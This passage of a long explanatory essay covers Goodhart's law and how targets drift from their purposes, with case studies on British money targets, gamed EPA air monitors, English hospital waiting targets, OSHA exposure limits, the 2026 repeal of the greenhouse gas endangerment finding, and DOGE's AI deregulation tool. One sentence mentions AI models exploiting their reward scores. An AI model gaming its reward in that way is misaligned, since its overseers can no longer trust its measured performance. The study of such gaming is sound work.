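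The EPA's decision to stop valuing health benefits in dollars poses a problem for critics of such numbers. Officials still had to decide how much pollution to allow from turbines, but they no longer published a figure that anyone could dispute. If the agency distrusts its estimates, it could instead report a break-even value, which is how much harm, in dollars, each ton of nitrogen oxides would have to do for the rule's benefits to equal its costs. The agency wouldn't have to rely on any single estimate of the harm, and readers could compare the break-even value with whichever estimate they trust.

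## What happens when people respond to the measure

Publishing a number lets outsiders check officials' reasoning. But the banks, factories and hospitals that officials want to influence also learn exactly what will count, and once they adapt, the number may become a worse guide to what matters. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England from 1969 to 1985. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* quotes the original version from his 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he wrote that a pattern in the statistics will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

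The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, came later. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin rephrased the law and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Goodhart's own version is about a relationship between two things, such as the amount of money and inflation. Statisticians can still count money accurately after that relationship has broken.

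### Britain's money targets

Goodhart was writing just after the relationship between interest rates and the amount of money people held had failed. In 1971 the Bank of England ended its ceilings on bank lending and planned to control the money supply through interest rates, relying on estimates of that relationship from past data. Broad money, which includes savings deposits as well as cash and current accounts, then grew by about a quarter in each of the next two years.

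The government still adopted a published target for broad money in 1976. *The long road to 1981* attributes the growing interest in such targets partly to a wish to placate financial markets. *The 1981 Budget* explains that the targets also came to restrain the Labour government's spending. Broad money suited that purpose because it rises when a government borrows from banks to pay its bills and the people it pays deposit the money. A limit on broad money therefore also limited how much the government could borrow without selling bonds to the public.

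Margaret Thatcher's government kept the same measure, £M3. In March 1980 it announced target ranges for £M3 growth, falling from 7–11 percent in the first year to 4–8 percent in the fourth. The statistical case for using £M3 was weak. According to *The 1981 Budget*, its link with inflation had broken down by the end of the 1970s, while the link between narrow money (mostly cash and current accounts) and total income had held. £M3 grew by nearly 20 percent in the first year. Inflation fell anyway, from about 22 percent in May 1980 to under 4 percent three years later.

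In the equation MV = Y, M is the stock of money, Y is the country's total income in current prices, and V, the velocity of money, is Y divided by M. A central bank can steer income by steering money only if velocity is predictable. In *Financial change and broad money*, a 1986 speech, the governor of the Bank of England said that officials had believed the relationship between money and income to be reasonably stable, but that the velocity of broad money had fallen by 4 percent a year since 1980. At that rate, money growth of 12 percent produces income growth of only about 7.5 percent. An official who assumed constant velocity would expect 12 percent and raise interest rates more than necessary.

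Much of this had little to do with the target. The government lifted controls on banks and foreign exchange around 1980, banks began competing for mortgages, and high interest rates made deposits attractive to savers. But some of the distortion was a direct response to control. Between 1973 and 1980 the Bank intermittently used a scheme nicknamed the corset, which penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by guaranteeing short-term debts that companies sold straight to investors. These worked much like a loan and a deposit, but £M3 did not include them. When the scheme ended in June 1980, much of the business returned to the banks' books, and £M3 jumped by about 5 percent the next month.

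Officials kept revising the target. For 1982–83 they set one range for three measures of money at once (Fforde, 1982, *Setting monetary objectives*). By the time of the governor's speech, Britain had met only two of its last six annual targets for £M3, one of them after raising the range. *Making a Modern Central Bank* adds that policymakers could not agree whether money was an objective, an indicator or an instrument. In his 1987 budget speech, the chancellor set a target of 2 to 6 percent for a narrow measure and promised to watch broad money and the exchange rate as well (Hansard, 1987). *British monetary targets 1976 to 1987* recounts that the government turned that year to keeping the pound in line with the German mark. It formally tied the pound to other European currencies in 1990. Markets broke the link in September 1992, and in October the chancellor set a target for inflation itself.

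Targeting money worked only if the bank hit its target and money still predicted inflation. Targeting inflation removed the second condition, which was the weakest part of the arrangement. The bank can now use money, wages, exchange rates or anything else that helps it forecast inflation, and can drop an indicator that stops working without changing its goal. But results take a long time to appear, which is why Svensson wanted banks to publish their forecasts.

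Congdon, a monetarist, disputed the view that unstable demand for money had discredited both the money targets and the practice of monitoring money at all. Monetarists gained some support when broad money grew quickly in the second half of the 1980s and inflation rose from about 3.5 percent in 1986 to almost 11 percent in the autumn of 1990. This is a good reason to keep monitoring broad money, but money had also grown quickly while inflation was falling, which is a reason against setting policy by broad money alone.

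### Noise, changed relationships and gaming

The British case combines several problems with different remedies. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Two of the four involve a change in the relationship between the measure and the goal, so this section groups them and uses three causes: selection on noise, a changed relationship and deliberate gaming.

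Noise does damage even when nobody reacts to the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height and ability go together, but imperfectly, so the tallest candidates will usually be less exceptional as players than they are in height. The size of the disappointment is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a hospital's score is P = V + N, where V is its true quality and N is random error. The two are independent, and both follow the same bell curve around zero. If a hospital scores 2, V and N are equally likely to be responsible, so each should account for half, and the expected true quality is 1. With bell curves of different widths, the expected quality is

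P × var(V) / (var(V) + var(N)),

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the error has three times the variance of true quality, a score of 2 implies a quality of only 0.5.

Picking the top scorer would still be the ministry's best choice, because expected quality rises with the score. This can stop being true if large errors are common enough. Suppose that, on top of the ordinary noise, a clerical error adds 10 points to one hospital in a thousand. A hospital scoring 3 has an expected quality of 1.5, but one scoring 10 almost certainly got there through a clerical error, and its expected quality is about zero. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves a general version of this. Goodhart's law has only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed, but if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, the highest scores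 go with lower true values.

A relationship can also change because somebody acts on it. Hospitals that answer letters quickly may also treat patients quickly, because good managers attend to both. If a ministry orders hospitals to answer letters faster, it has no reason to expect faster treatment. A relationship may also hold only within the range people have seen, and fail when officials push the measure beyond it. Gaming differs from both cases because somebody manipulates the measure, as the banks did under the corset. The same distinctions appear in research on AI models that exploit their scores, such as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

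Officials can deal with noise by discounting extreme scores or collecting more data. If the relationship between the measure and the goal has changed, more data from the past does not help and may only make them more confident of the wrong answer. They can respond to gaming with audits, measures that people cannot easily manipulate, or smaller rewards.

### Cleaner air on the days that count

Gaming is hard to detect because the measure is often the only record of what people did. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, got around this problem by using satellite readings. To save money, the EPA has let many of its particle monitors run only every sixth day, on dates it publishes in advance. Zou compared readings from 2001 to 2013 around 1,193 such sites on days with and without monitoring. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so the air should have been equally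 dirty on both.

The air around monitors that ran intermittently was 1.6 percent dirtier on the days they were off, a gap about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days in each cycle did not differ significantly from one another. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other toxic pollutants, which mostly followed the same schedule but were not used to enforce a standard. The most persuasive evidence comes from 490 monitoring sites that closed. The gap disappeared after they closed, because pollution rose on what had been monitoring days. Somebody had apparently been holding pollution down on those days without raising it on others to compensate.

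The gap was over 7 percent when the previous month's particle level had exceeded the annual limit, then 15 micrograms, and close to zero when the air had been clean. Zou suspects that local governments helped coordinate this, because they follow the readings closely and face penalties if their area fails to meet the limit. Officials in 346 cities and other areas were 10 percent more likely on monitoring days to issue a public warning asking people to do things like drive less. That difference accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, and Zou did not observe any official asking a factory to cut back.

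If particles at ground level follow the satellite readings, a 1.6 percent gap would let a county with a true average of 9.1 micrograms record 9.0. A 7 percent gap all year would hide about half a microgram. The bias is therefore small in most places and largest in counties close to failing, where the EPA most needs an accurate reading.

Monitoring more often seems to remove most of the problem. Around monitors that ran every third day, the gap was under 0.3 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Running a site cost about $41,000 a year for daily monitoring and $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day, according to the EPA's 1993 figures. But operators can also turn a monitor off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found signs of strategic shutdowns in clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan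 areas.

### Paying for one task and losing another

Strong rewards can backfire even if everyone reports honestly. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1991. In their model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Even without a reward, the worker puts some effort into every task, out of professional pride or because moderate work isn't unpleasant. But effort on one task makes effort on another more tiring, so rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest.

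Suppose a hospital measures how promptly a surgeon operates but doesn't measure follow-up care. Without a bonus, the surgeon puts 4 units of effort into each. A bonus takes 1 unit of effort from follow-up care for every 2 it adds to operating promptly. Prompt surgery is worth little without follow-up care, so the table shows the value of the surgeon's work as the product of the two efforts.

| Bonus for prompt surgery | Effort on surgery | Effort on follow-up care | Value to patients |
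|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Small | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Large | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The surgeon does the most work under the large bonus, 12 units instead of 8, but the patients don't benefit at all. This result depends on follow-up care being indispensable. If patients' benefit were the sum of the two efforts, the large bonus would be best. An employer therefore has to judge, without measurements, how much harm neglecting the unmeasured task would do.

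### Hospital waiting times in England

In 2000 the English health service began experimenting with very strong incentives. It set a maximum wait of 18 months for planned hospital treatment by March 2001, to fall in steps to 6 months by the end of 2005. The limit reached 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. The government published every hospital's results, rated hospitals from zero to three stars, and could dismiss the managers of those that failed. Critics called the system "targets and terror". Scotland, which had shared most of England's health policies until 1999, did not adopt this system.

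Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland from 1997 to 2004. They subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England to remove anything that affected both equally. By this method, the policy cut the share of patients waiting more than six months by about 20 percent, the share waiting more than nine months by 35 percent, and the share waiting more than a year by 60 percent. Allowing for growth in health spending or staffing made the estimated effects smaller but did not eliminate them. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming & Shaming*, compared England with Wales and also found that England's regime shortened waits.

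Scotland and England counted waiting patients differently, which complicated the comparison. Scotland's published figures left out several groups, including patients whom hospitals had classed as unavailable or low priority, and in December 2002 the excluded patients made up 28 percent of everyone waiting. On the published figures almost nobody in Scotland waited more than a year, but under English counting rules many did. Propper and colleagues therefore also used records of patients leaving hospital, which neither government used to judge performance, and found much the same effect.

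*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), by the same team, looked for harm elsewhere in hospital care. The average wait had fallen by 13 days, and planned admissions had risen by 11 percent relative to Scotland. There was no sign that hospitals were sending patients home sooner or treating fewer emergencies, and death rates had not worsened. Hospitals did manipulate the lists to some extent. When the share of a hospital's patients about to breach the target rose by one percentage point, the hospital admitted about 40 more patients that quarter, but it also removed 14 more from the list and suspended 8 more. Time under suspension did not count as waiting.

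*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) presents more damaging evidence from inspections and audits. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40 percent. After the target began to count towards star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 percent. But inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" their times, and some records showed a suspiciously large number of arrivals at eight minutes. Services also disagreed about which calls were life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10 percent in that category and others more than half.

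Official figures for 2004–05 showed that emergency departments dealt with 96 percent of patients within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had been dealt with in that time. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure they could see them in time. In the worst case Bevan and Hood report, a hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. This case closely fits Holmström and Milgrom's model.

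These findings are compatible. The discharge records are good evidence that waits really fell, and the inspections show that a sizeable minority of organisations gamed the figures. Death rates among treated patients could not have revealed the harm to the eye patients, or to anyone a hospital took off its list and never treated. The total amount of gaming is unknown because nobody regularly audited the data, much of which came from the organisations being assessed. Bevan and Hood recommend filling this "audit hole" and making random inspections.

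Strong incentives worked better on waiting times than one might expect from the model. Propper and colleagues suggest that almost everyone, including hospital staff, already thought the waits were too long, so the target gave them a shared mission. Hospitals also had extra money and several years' notice of each new limit. The target also measured what patients were complaining about, so a hospital that wanted a better figure usually had to treat people sooner.

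### The thermostat problem

When a control works well, its effect can disappear from the data. Milton Friedman explained this with a thermostat. Suppose the temperature outside is −10, 0 and 10 degrees on three days, and a furnace burns 30, 20 and 10 litres of oil to keep the house at 20 degrees. An observer who compared oil use with indoor temperature would find no relationship and might conclude that the furnace does nothing. If the thermostat responded slightly too weakly, the house would be coolest on the days the furnace burned the most oil, and the observer might conclude that burning oil makes houses cold.

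If a central bank raises its interest rate whenever it sees inflation coming, and judges the amount correctly, inflation stays near 2 percent whether rates are high or low. The indicators it relies on will also seem to lose their value. If fast wage growth used to mean higher inflation a year later, and the bank now responds to wages in time, wage growth will stop predicting inflation. CERF's *Goodhart's Law and Monetary Policy* cites economists' poor record of forecasting inflation from such indicators as an example of Goodhart's law, but that record may be partly due to central banks using the indicators well.

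The same explanation may partly account for the weak link between unemployment and inflation in the 2010s. If a central bank concluded from that weak link that unemployment no longer affects inflation, and stopped responding to unemployment, the old relationship could return. The thermostat analogy doesn't explain Britain's experience with £M3 well, though, because inflation in the early 1980s was far from steady.

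To measure how interest rates affect inflation, economists look for rate changes that were not a response to the inflation outlook, just as someone measuring a furnace's effect would need to change its setting for a reason unrelated to the weather. Such rate changes are rare and usually small, and people disagree about which ones qualify. Researchers therefore have little evidence of how a successful central bank controls inflation.

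### Which targets last

A target is hardest to game when the easiest way to improve the number is to do what the target was meant to encourage. It also helps if someone other than the people being measured collects the data, and if there is a second measure that nobody has a reason to distort, such as Zou's satellite readings or the hospital discharge records. The eight-minute ambulance target lacked most of these protections. Ambulance services recorded their own response times, decided which calls counted, and could turn a miss into a success by changing one digit of a recorded time.

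Inflation targets do well by these standards. The price index measures something close to what "stable prices" means, and a separate agency usually compiles it. Shops have no reason to set prices to please the central bank. Firms' response to the target can even help, because a firm that expects 2 percent inflation has less reason to raise its own prices by 5 percent. By contrast, banks and savers could make money by moving funds in and out of the deposits that counted toward £M3.

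The protection depends on the statistics office staying independent. Argentina's government took control of its consumer price index in 2007, and for years afterwards official inflation was roughly 10 percent while private economists estimated 20 percent or more. Argentina had no inflation target at the time, but the government had a similar reason to want a low figure because it owed interest on bonds linked to the index.

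Money targets did not fail everywhere. Germany's Bundesbank kept one from the mid-1970s until the euro replaced the mark, and missed it about half the time. Inflation stayed low by international standards, and people trusted the bank enough to accept its explanations for the misses. The bank was also willing to miss the target when it conflicted with the inflation goal it was meant to serve.

In the early 1980s, the money supply measure £M3 overshot its target and inflation fell anyway, so it was no longer clear why the target was worth hitting. Britain has had an inflation target since 1992 and kept it even after inflation passed 11 percent in 2022. The Bank of England had missed the target, but few people doubted that lower inflation was worth having.

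## How targets depart from their purpose without gaming

A target can stop serving its mandate even when results are reported honestly. The target may leave out something important or stay fixed while knowledge advances, or officials may reinterpret the mandate's wording. In most rich countries, inflation stayed low in the years before 2008 without anyone tampering with a price index, but a financial crisis then put millions of people out of work.

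### Price stability before the 2008 crisis

Between 2000 and 2007, American household debt rose from about 95 percent of disposable income to about 130 percent. Financial firms increasingly funded mortgages with loans they had to repay within days or weeks. Consumer price indexes don't measure debt or how firms fund their lending, and core inflation stayed close to 2 percent. When house prices fell, lenders refused to renew the short-term loans, and unemployment rose from 5 percent at the end of 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009. Congress had founded the Fed in 1913 largely to prevent banking panics, but it left financial stability out of the monetary policy goals it wrote in 1977.

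Some economists had warned that stable prices were not enough. William White and Claudio Borio, then colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, argued that cheap imports and rising productivity could hold inflation down while low interest rates fed a lending boom. They wanted central banks to "lean against the wind" by raising rates when credit and asset prices grew unusually fast together, even if the inflation forecast was on target. John Taylor argued in 2007 that the Fed could have avoided much of the housing boom by following his rule, which prescribed higher rates from 2002. The Fed instead cut its rate to 1 percent in June 2003 and left it there for a year.

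Ben Bernanke replied in 2010 that the rule gives rates much closer to the Fed's if one uses the inflation forecasts officials had at the time. He also found that, across some twenty countries, differences in monetary policy explained only about 5 percent of the differences in how fast house prices rose. He thought the crisis called for better regulation.

Leaning against the wind also raises unemployment. Suppose an interest rate one point higher for a year adds half a point to unemployment for a year, while a crisis adds five points for two years. The crisis then adds 20 times as much unemployment as the rate rise, so the rise is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a crisis by at least 5 percentage points. Lars Svensson, who had developed the theory of forecast targeting, published a much fuller version of this calculation in 2017 and found that the effect on the chance of a crisis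 was far too small to justify the higher rate.

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, raised its rate from 0.25 to 2 percent in 2010 and 2011, partly because it worried about household debt. Svensson, then a deputy governor, voted against most of the increases. Unemployment stayed at about 8 percent, inflation fell to around zero, and by early 2015 the bank had cut its rate below zero. The policy plainly caused the bank to miss its inflation target, though its defenders can say that nobody knows what would have happened to Swedish debt without it.

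Regulators can act on the danger more directly, by making banks hold more capital or limiting how much people can borrow against a house, but before 2008 they mostly didn't. In 1994 Congress gave the Fed power to ban unfair mortgage practices by any lender, but the Fed didn't issue broad rules under that power until July 2008. In Britain, the government moved bank supervision out of the Bank of England soon after giving the Bank control of interest rates, so the officials who watched the whole economy no longer supervised the banks.

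Regulation also has a gap, because lending tends to move to firms outside the regulator's reach. Jeremy Stein, then a Fed governor, argued in 2013 that monetary policy reaches those firms too because it "gets in all of the cracks". That is a good reason to keep interest rates in reserve, but the Swedish experience and Svensson's arithmetic favour giving the job to regulators first, with their own mandate and tools. On that view, the inflation target was a reasonable target for interest rates, and the mistake was to treat meeting it as evidence that the economy was safe.

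### Workplace limits from 1971

Legal limits on workplace chemicals have departed from their purpose because they have hardly changed. In 1971, OSHA used a temporary power to adopt existing standards without its usual procedure. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) explains that about 400 of the limits came from a 1968 list by a private association of industrial hygienists, the ACGIH. They deal mostly with immediate harm, such as poisoning, and do not reflect later research on illnesses that develop over years at lower exposures.

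Carbon disulfide, a solvent used to make rayon, damages the nerves and the heart. The limits below are averages over a working day.

| Source | Carbon disulfide, parts per million |
|---|---|
| OSHA's legal limit, from 1971 | 20 |
| OSHA's 1989 update, which a court struck down | 4 |
| Recommendation of the government's occupational health institute, from 1977 | 1 |
| Current ACGIH guideline | 1 |

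An employer can therefore comply with the law at 20 times the level that government scientists recommend.

OSHA tried to update the whole list at once in 1989. It lowered 212 limits and added 164 new ones, starting from the hygienists' latest list. For most chemicals, it checked whether studies had found harm below the existing limit and, if they had, chose a lower limit with a margin for safety, without calculating the risk. It surveyed 5,700 firms to test feasibility. OSHA expected the rule to prevent 683 deaths a year.

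Industry groups objected that the agency had handled too many substances too quickly, and unions objected that several limits were too weak. They challenged only 23 of the 428 limits, but in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down all 428. OSHA had to show how large the risk from each substance was, why the new limit was the right response, and that each industry could comply. The agency had averaged costs over broad sectors, and the judges pointed out that an average can hide ruinous costs to a small industry.

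Those are fair demands to make of a new rule, but the decision left the 1971 limits in force, and OSHA had never made such findings for them. The unions had sued for stricter limits, and the 1971 limits were looser than the ones they had challenged.

Starting in 1995, OSHA then cut its list of priority substances from 60 to 20 and then to 7, which it studied for several years without issuing a rule for any of them. Exposure to some, including carbon disulfide, had fallen considerably by then, and firms had adopted controls voluntarily, so the legal limits overstate what many workers now breathe. For others, OSHA decided that finishing the analysis would take too many of its resources.

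By 2014, OSHA had limits for about 470 substances and had written full modern standards for about 30 of them. At that pace, the rest would take about 600 years. Hardly anyone defends the old limits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and professional associations supported updating them in 2011, but agreeing that the limits are out of date does not settle how to replace them. The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls this "policy drift": a rule's effect changes because its text stays the same while circumstances change.

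### How far an agency can move

Officials can also change what a mandate means without a new law. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast called this "bureaucratic drift" in two articles in 1987 and 1989. In their model, legislators write a bargain into a statute, and an agency later moves policy towards its own preferences. Congress can reverse the drift only by passing another law, and everyone whose consent that law needs must prefer the new policy to the agency's.

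Suppose policies on a pollutant lie on a scale from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (very strict regulation), and everyone prefers policies closer to their own position. A new law needs the support of the House and the president. It also usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the sixtieth senator's position matters. The numbers below are invented to resemble the politics of greenhouse gases.

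| | House | Sixtieth senator | President | Policies that no new law can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 to 8 |
| 2026 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 to 6 |

In 2011, an agency that set policy at 8 was safe, because the president would veto any reduction. If it had set policy at 9, the president would have joined the others in bringing it back to 8. By 2026 a new president was in office, and policy at 8 was outside the protected range. Congress could have lowered it, but only to 4, because the sixtieth senator preferred 6 and would reject anything further from 6 than the existing policy. An agency that shared the president's views could move policy to 1. The president could therefore get a larger change from the agency than from Congress.

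Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but it rarely does. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast concluded that legislators are better off controlling an agency in advance, through its procedures. Requirements to publish a proposal, disclose the evidence and answer comments slow the agency down and alert the groups that the proposal would hurt. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle answered in 1989 that legislators also have to worry about their successors. If an agency is insulated enough to protect the original bargain from the next Congress, it is also freer to drift from that bargain.

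### The greenhouse gas finding and its repeal

The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to regulate emissions from new vehicles if the Administrator judges that they add to air pollution that could reasonably be expected to "endanger public health or welfare". In 1999, 19 organisations asked the agency to apply this to greenhouse gases. It refused in 2003, saying it had no authority to do so. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held by 5–4 that greenhouse gases are "air pollutants" under the Act, and that the agency could decline to regulate them only for reasons connected with the statute.

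In December 2009 the EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare through effects such as heat waves, worse air quality and rising seas. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) notes that American vehicles produced about 4 percent of the world's greenhouse gases in 2005, more than the total from any country except China, the United States, Russia and India. The finding required the agency to set emission standards for cars and trucks, which it tightened several times up to 2024.

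Congress neither ordered this programme nor stopped it. Resolutions against the finding failed in 2010. In 2011 the House passed a bill to take greenhouse gases out of the Act, but it did not pass the Senate. A later bill to write them into the Act also failed. The model predicts this outcome for a policy inside the protected range.

On February 12, 2026, under Lee Zeldin, the EPA repealed the endangerment finding and all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) argues that "air pollution" in this part of the Act means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. This reading covers smog but excludes carbon dioxide, which does its damage by mixing into the global atmosphere. The agency adds that responding to climate change is so important economically and politically that Congress would have had to assign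 the task clearly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used this principle, the major questions doctrine, to limit the EPA's power over electricity generation. The agency also says that *Massachusetts* settled what an "air pollutant" is but never required a climate programme.

The challengers argue that the Act obliges the EPA to regulate pollutants that endanger the public, as Baker Donelson's *EPA's Endangerment Finding Repealed* reports. Much of the Act's text supports them. It defines an air pollutant as any substance that enters the outdoor air, and it lists "climate" among the effects on welfare. Congress can hardly have meant to exclude a kind of harm that it named. The EPA's best argument is the major questions doctrine, because general wording is a weak basis for a power to reshape the car industry. But the Supreme Court has already applied that wording to greenhouse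 gases in a case about vehicles, and the agency has to show why that decision doesn't settle the question.

The EPA's other argument is that regulating vehicle emissions is futile. It estimates that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would lower the global temperature in 2100 by 0.037°C and the sea level by 1.4 centimetres. The standards would achieve perhaps half of that, at a cost the agency puts in the trillions of dollars. Law360's *Top Enviro Policy Developments* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2007, although the Court was then deciding whether Massachusetts could sue, not what the EPA had to find. The same argument would let almost every country call its own cuts futile, because almost every country emits less than American vehicles do. In its 2009 finding, the EPA had answered that all contributors "must do their part".

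The agency had originally proposed to dispute the climate science as well, but it dropped that ground from the final rule. That argument had relied partly on a report from a working group that a judge later found the Department of Energy had formed unlawfully. A later Administrator could reverse a scientific judgment by making a new one, but if the courts accept that the Act gives no authority over greenhouse gases, only a new law could restore the standards. On the line above, such a ruling would keep policy near 0 until the House, the Senate and the president agreed to move it.

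### The litigation so far

Health and environmental groups filed the first challenge to the repeal on February 18, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, and a coalition of states followed in March. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) lists 24 states, 10 cities and five counties in the coalition. The repeal took effect on April 20.

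Most of the dispute since then has been about procedure. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program records that the challengers asked the EPA in April to reconsider the final rule because it relied on technical analysis done after the public comment period. The EPA replies that commenters had submitted climate modelling and that it checked their results. The complaint illustrates how McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's advance controls work, since the duty to disclose evidence gives the losing side grounds to sue even where the statute's meaning is in doubt.

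The D.C. Circuit has moved slowly. Its April 22 order set dates for preliminary motions but not for the main briefs, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). In May, challengers asked the court to suspend the repeal. In July, most of them asked for a 30-day pause so that the EPA could redo its futility analysis, according to Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects they are trying to delay the case until a new president takes office in 2029. That would be a sensible strategy under the model, though the standards remain repealed while they wait. The case was still pending on November 19, according to Jones's *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (2026).

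### When the procedure becomes the purpose

In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described a slower kind of departure, which he called the displacement of goals. An organisation needs its staff to follow rules reliably, so it trains them to do so and promotes those who do. In time they come to value the rules for their own sake, and in Merton's words "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". They then apply the rules even where doing so defeats their purpose.

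Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had not lived in the United States for five years without a break, having spent part of that time in Antarctica on Byrd's expedition. The rule exists to test attachment to the country, which Balchen's absence gave no reason to doubt.

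After 1992, OSHA spent years on risk assessments for seven chemicals and produced no new limits. The agency had not forgotten what the assessments were for, and in 2014 it complained that its analytical methods had limited its ability to put the most dangerous hazards first. It kept to those methods because it expected another court to strike down anything less. Retraining staff might help an agency that has come to value procedure for its own sake, but it would do little for OSHA, which would need Congress to change what it has to prove.

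### Drift or legitimate updating

Judging whether an institution has drifted from its purpose requires knowing what that purpose was. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast look to the bargain that the enacting legislators struck. Shepsle objected in 1992 that Congress is "a 'they,' not an 'it'". Members vote for the same words for different reasons. The Senate passed its version of the 1970 Clean Air Act with no votes against, which is hard to imagine if "endanger public health or welfare" had meant the same definite thing to every senator.

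A mandate worded as a compromise still rules out some policies. If policies are placed along a numbered line and the wording would have satisfied people who wanted anything from 3 to 7, a policy of 9 is drift, but a move from 4 to 6 may not be. Within that range, the reasons for a change are better evidence of drift than its direction. An institution that is updating its policy rather than drifting should be able to name a fact that has changed, and should be willing to move back if the fact changes back. The Fed's adoption and later abandonment of average inflation targeting passes this test, regardless of the policy's merits, because officials tied both decisions largely to how likely interest rates were to hit their floor.

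The carbon disulfide limit has departed from its purpose because it has not been updated, though no official chose this departure. That purpose was unusually clear, because the Senate's report on the 1970 workplace safety law called it essential that standards be "constantly improved and replaced as new knowledge and techniques are developed".

Changed facts help justify the 2009 finding, since scientists knew far more about greenhouse gases than they had in 1970. The finding is harder to justify given how much power followed from it. The EPA itself had warned in 2008 that using the Act this way could "touch every household in the land", and few members of Congress in 1970 can have expected that.

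The EPA bases the repeal on new Supreme Court decisions and new climate modelling, not on any finding that the gases are less harmful. Its view of what vehicles emit has also barely changed. In 2024 it estimated that its latest standards would prevent 8,225 million tons of greenhouse gases by 2055, and in 2026 that the repeal would add 8,300 million. Judged by whether the facts have changed, the repeal looks more like the result of a change of officeholders than an update. Zeldin argues that the drift happened in 2009 and that the repeal undoes it. If the EPA's reading of "air pollution" is right, his argument holds, and no amount of new science would have justified the finding. Judges will have to decide what the words allowed in the first place, because the test of changed facts can't settle that.

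Congress's inaction doesn't settle it either, because one president's veto can stop a law that most legislators want. Supporters of the finding can say that Congress let it stand for 16 years, and supporters of the repeal may one day say the same about the repeal.

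## AI systems given broad government objectives

In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump created and Elon Musk at first led, built an AI tool to interpret the statutes behind federal regulations, a job usually done by lawyers and judges, and recommend which regulations to delete. The tool, SweetREX, is named after its creator, Christopher Sweet, a third-year economics undergraduate. It runs mainly on Google's Gemini, a commercial language model, according to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*.

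### From "unnecessary burdens" to "statutorily required"

*DOGE's AI tool misreads law* (Thubron) summarises slides that The Washington Post obtained in July 2025. DOGE planned to run its AI tool on about 200,000 federal regulations and delete half of them before the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration, in January 2026.

An executive order of February 2025 told agencies to look for regulations that were unlawful, cost more than they were worth or held back business. *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a release of slides and staff instructions, shows how DOGE narrowed this public goal in stages.

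| Stage | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Executive order | Rules that are unlawful, too costly or a burden on small businesses |
| Instructions to the model | An assessment against nine criteria, from lacking "a clear basis" in the statute to merely repeating it |
| First question for staff | "Statutorily Required", YES or NO |
| Goal for the whole government | A list of half of all regulations to delete |

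Asking whether a statute requires a rule's text, yes or no, changed the meaning of the goal. Much useful regulation is allowed by statute but not specifically required. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires a limit on fine particles but not the specific limit of 9 micrograms. DOGE took some of its criteria from *Loper Bright*, which requires judges to decide whether an agency stayed within its authority. Whether a statute requires the text is a much stricter test, and it tends to flag the details that Congress left agencies to fill in.

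Another criterion marked a regulation as redundant if it restated the statute without adding detail. A regulation could therefore be deleted as repetition if it kept close to the law's wording, or as not required if it went further.

The model also lacked information it needed for some of its judgments. Three of the criteria concerned policy, including whether a rule's costs to private parties "appear to outweigh public benefits". But DOGE listed only legal sources for the analysis, namely the authorities cited for each regulation and the text of the statutes. Statutes rarely record what a rule costs or how many injuries it prevents, so the model could only produce guesses based on its training data.

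### What it took to keep a rule

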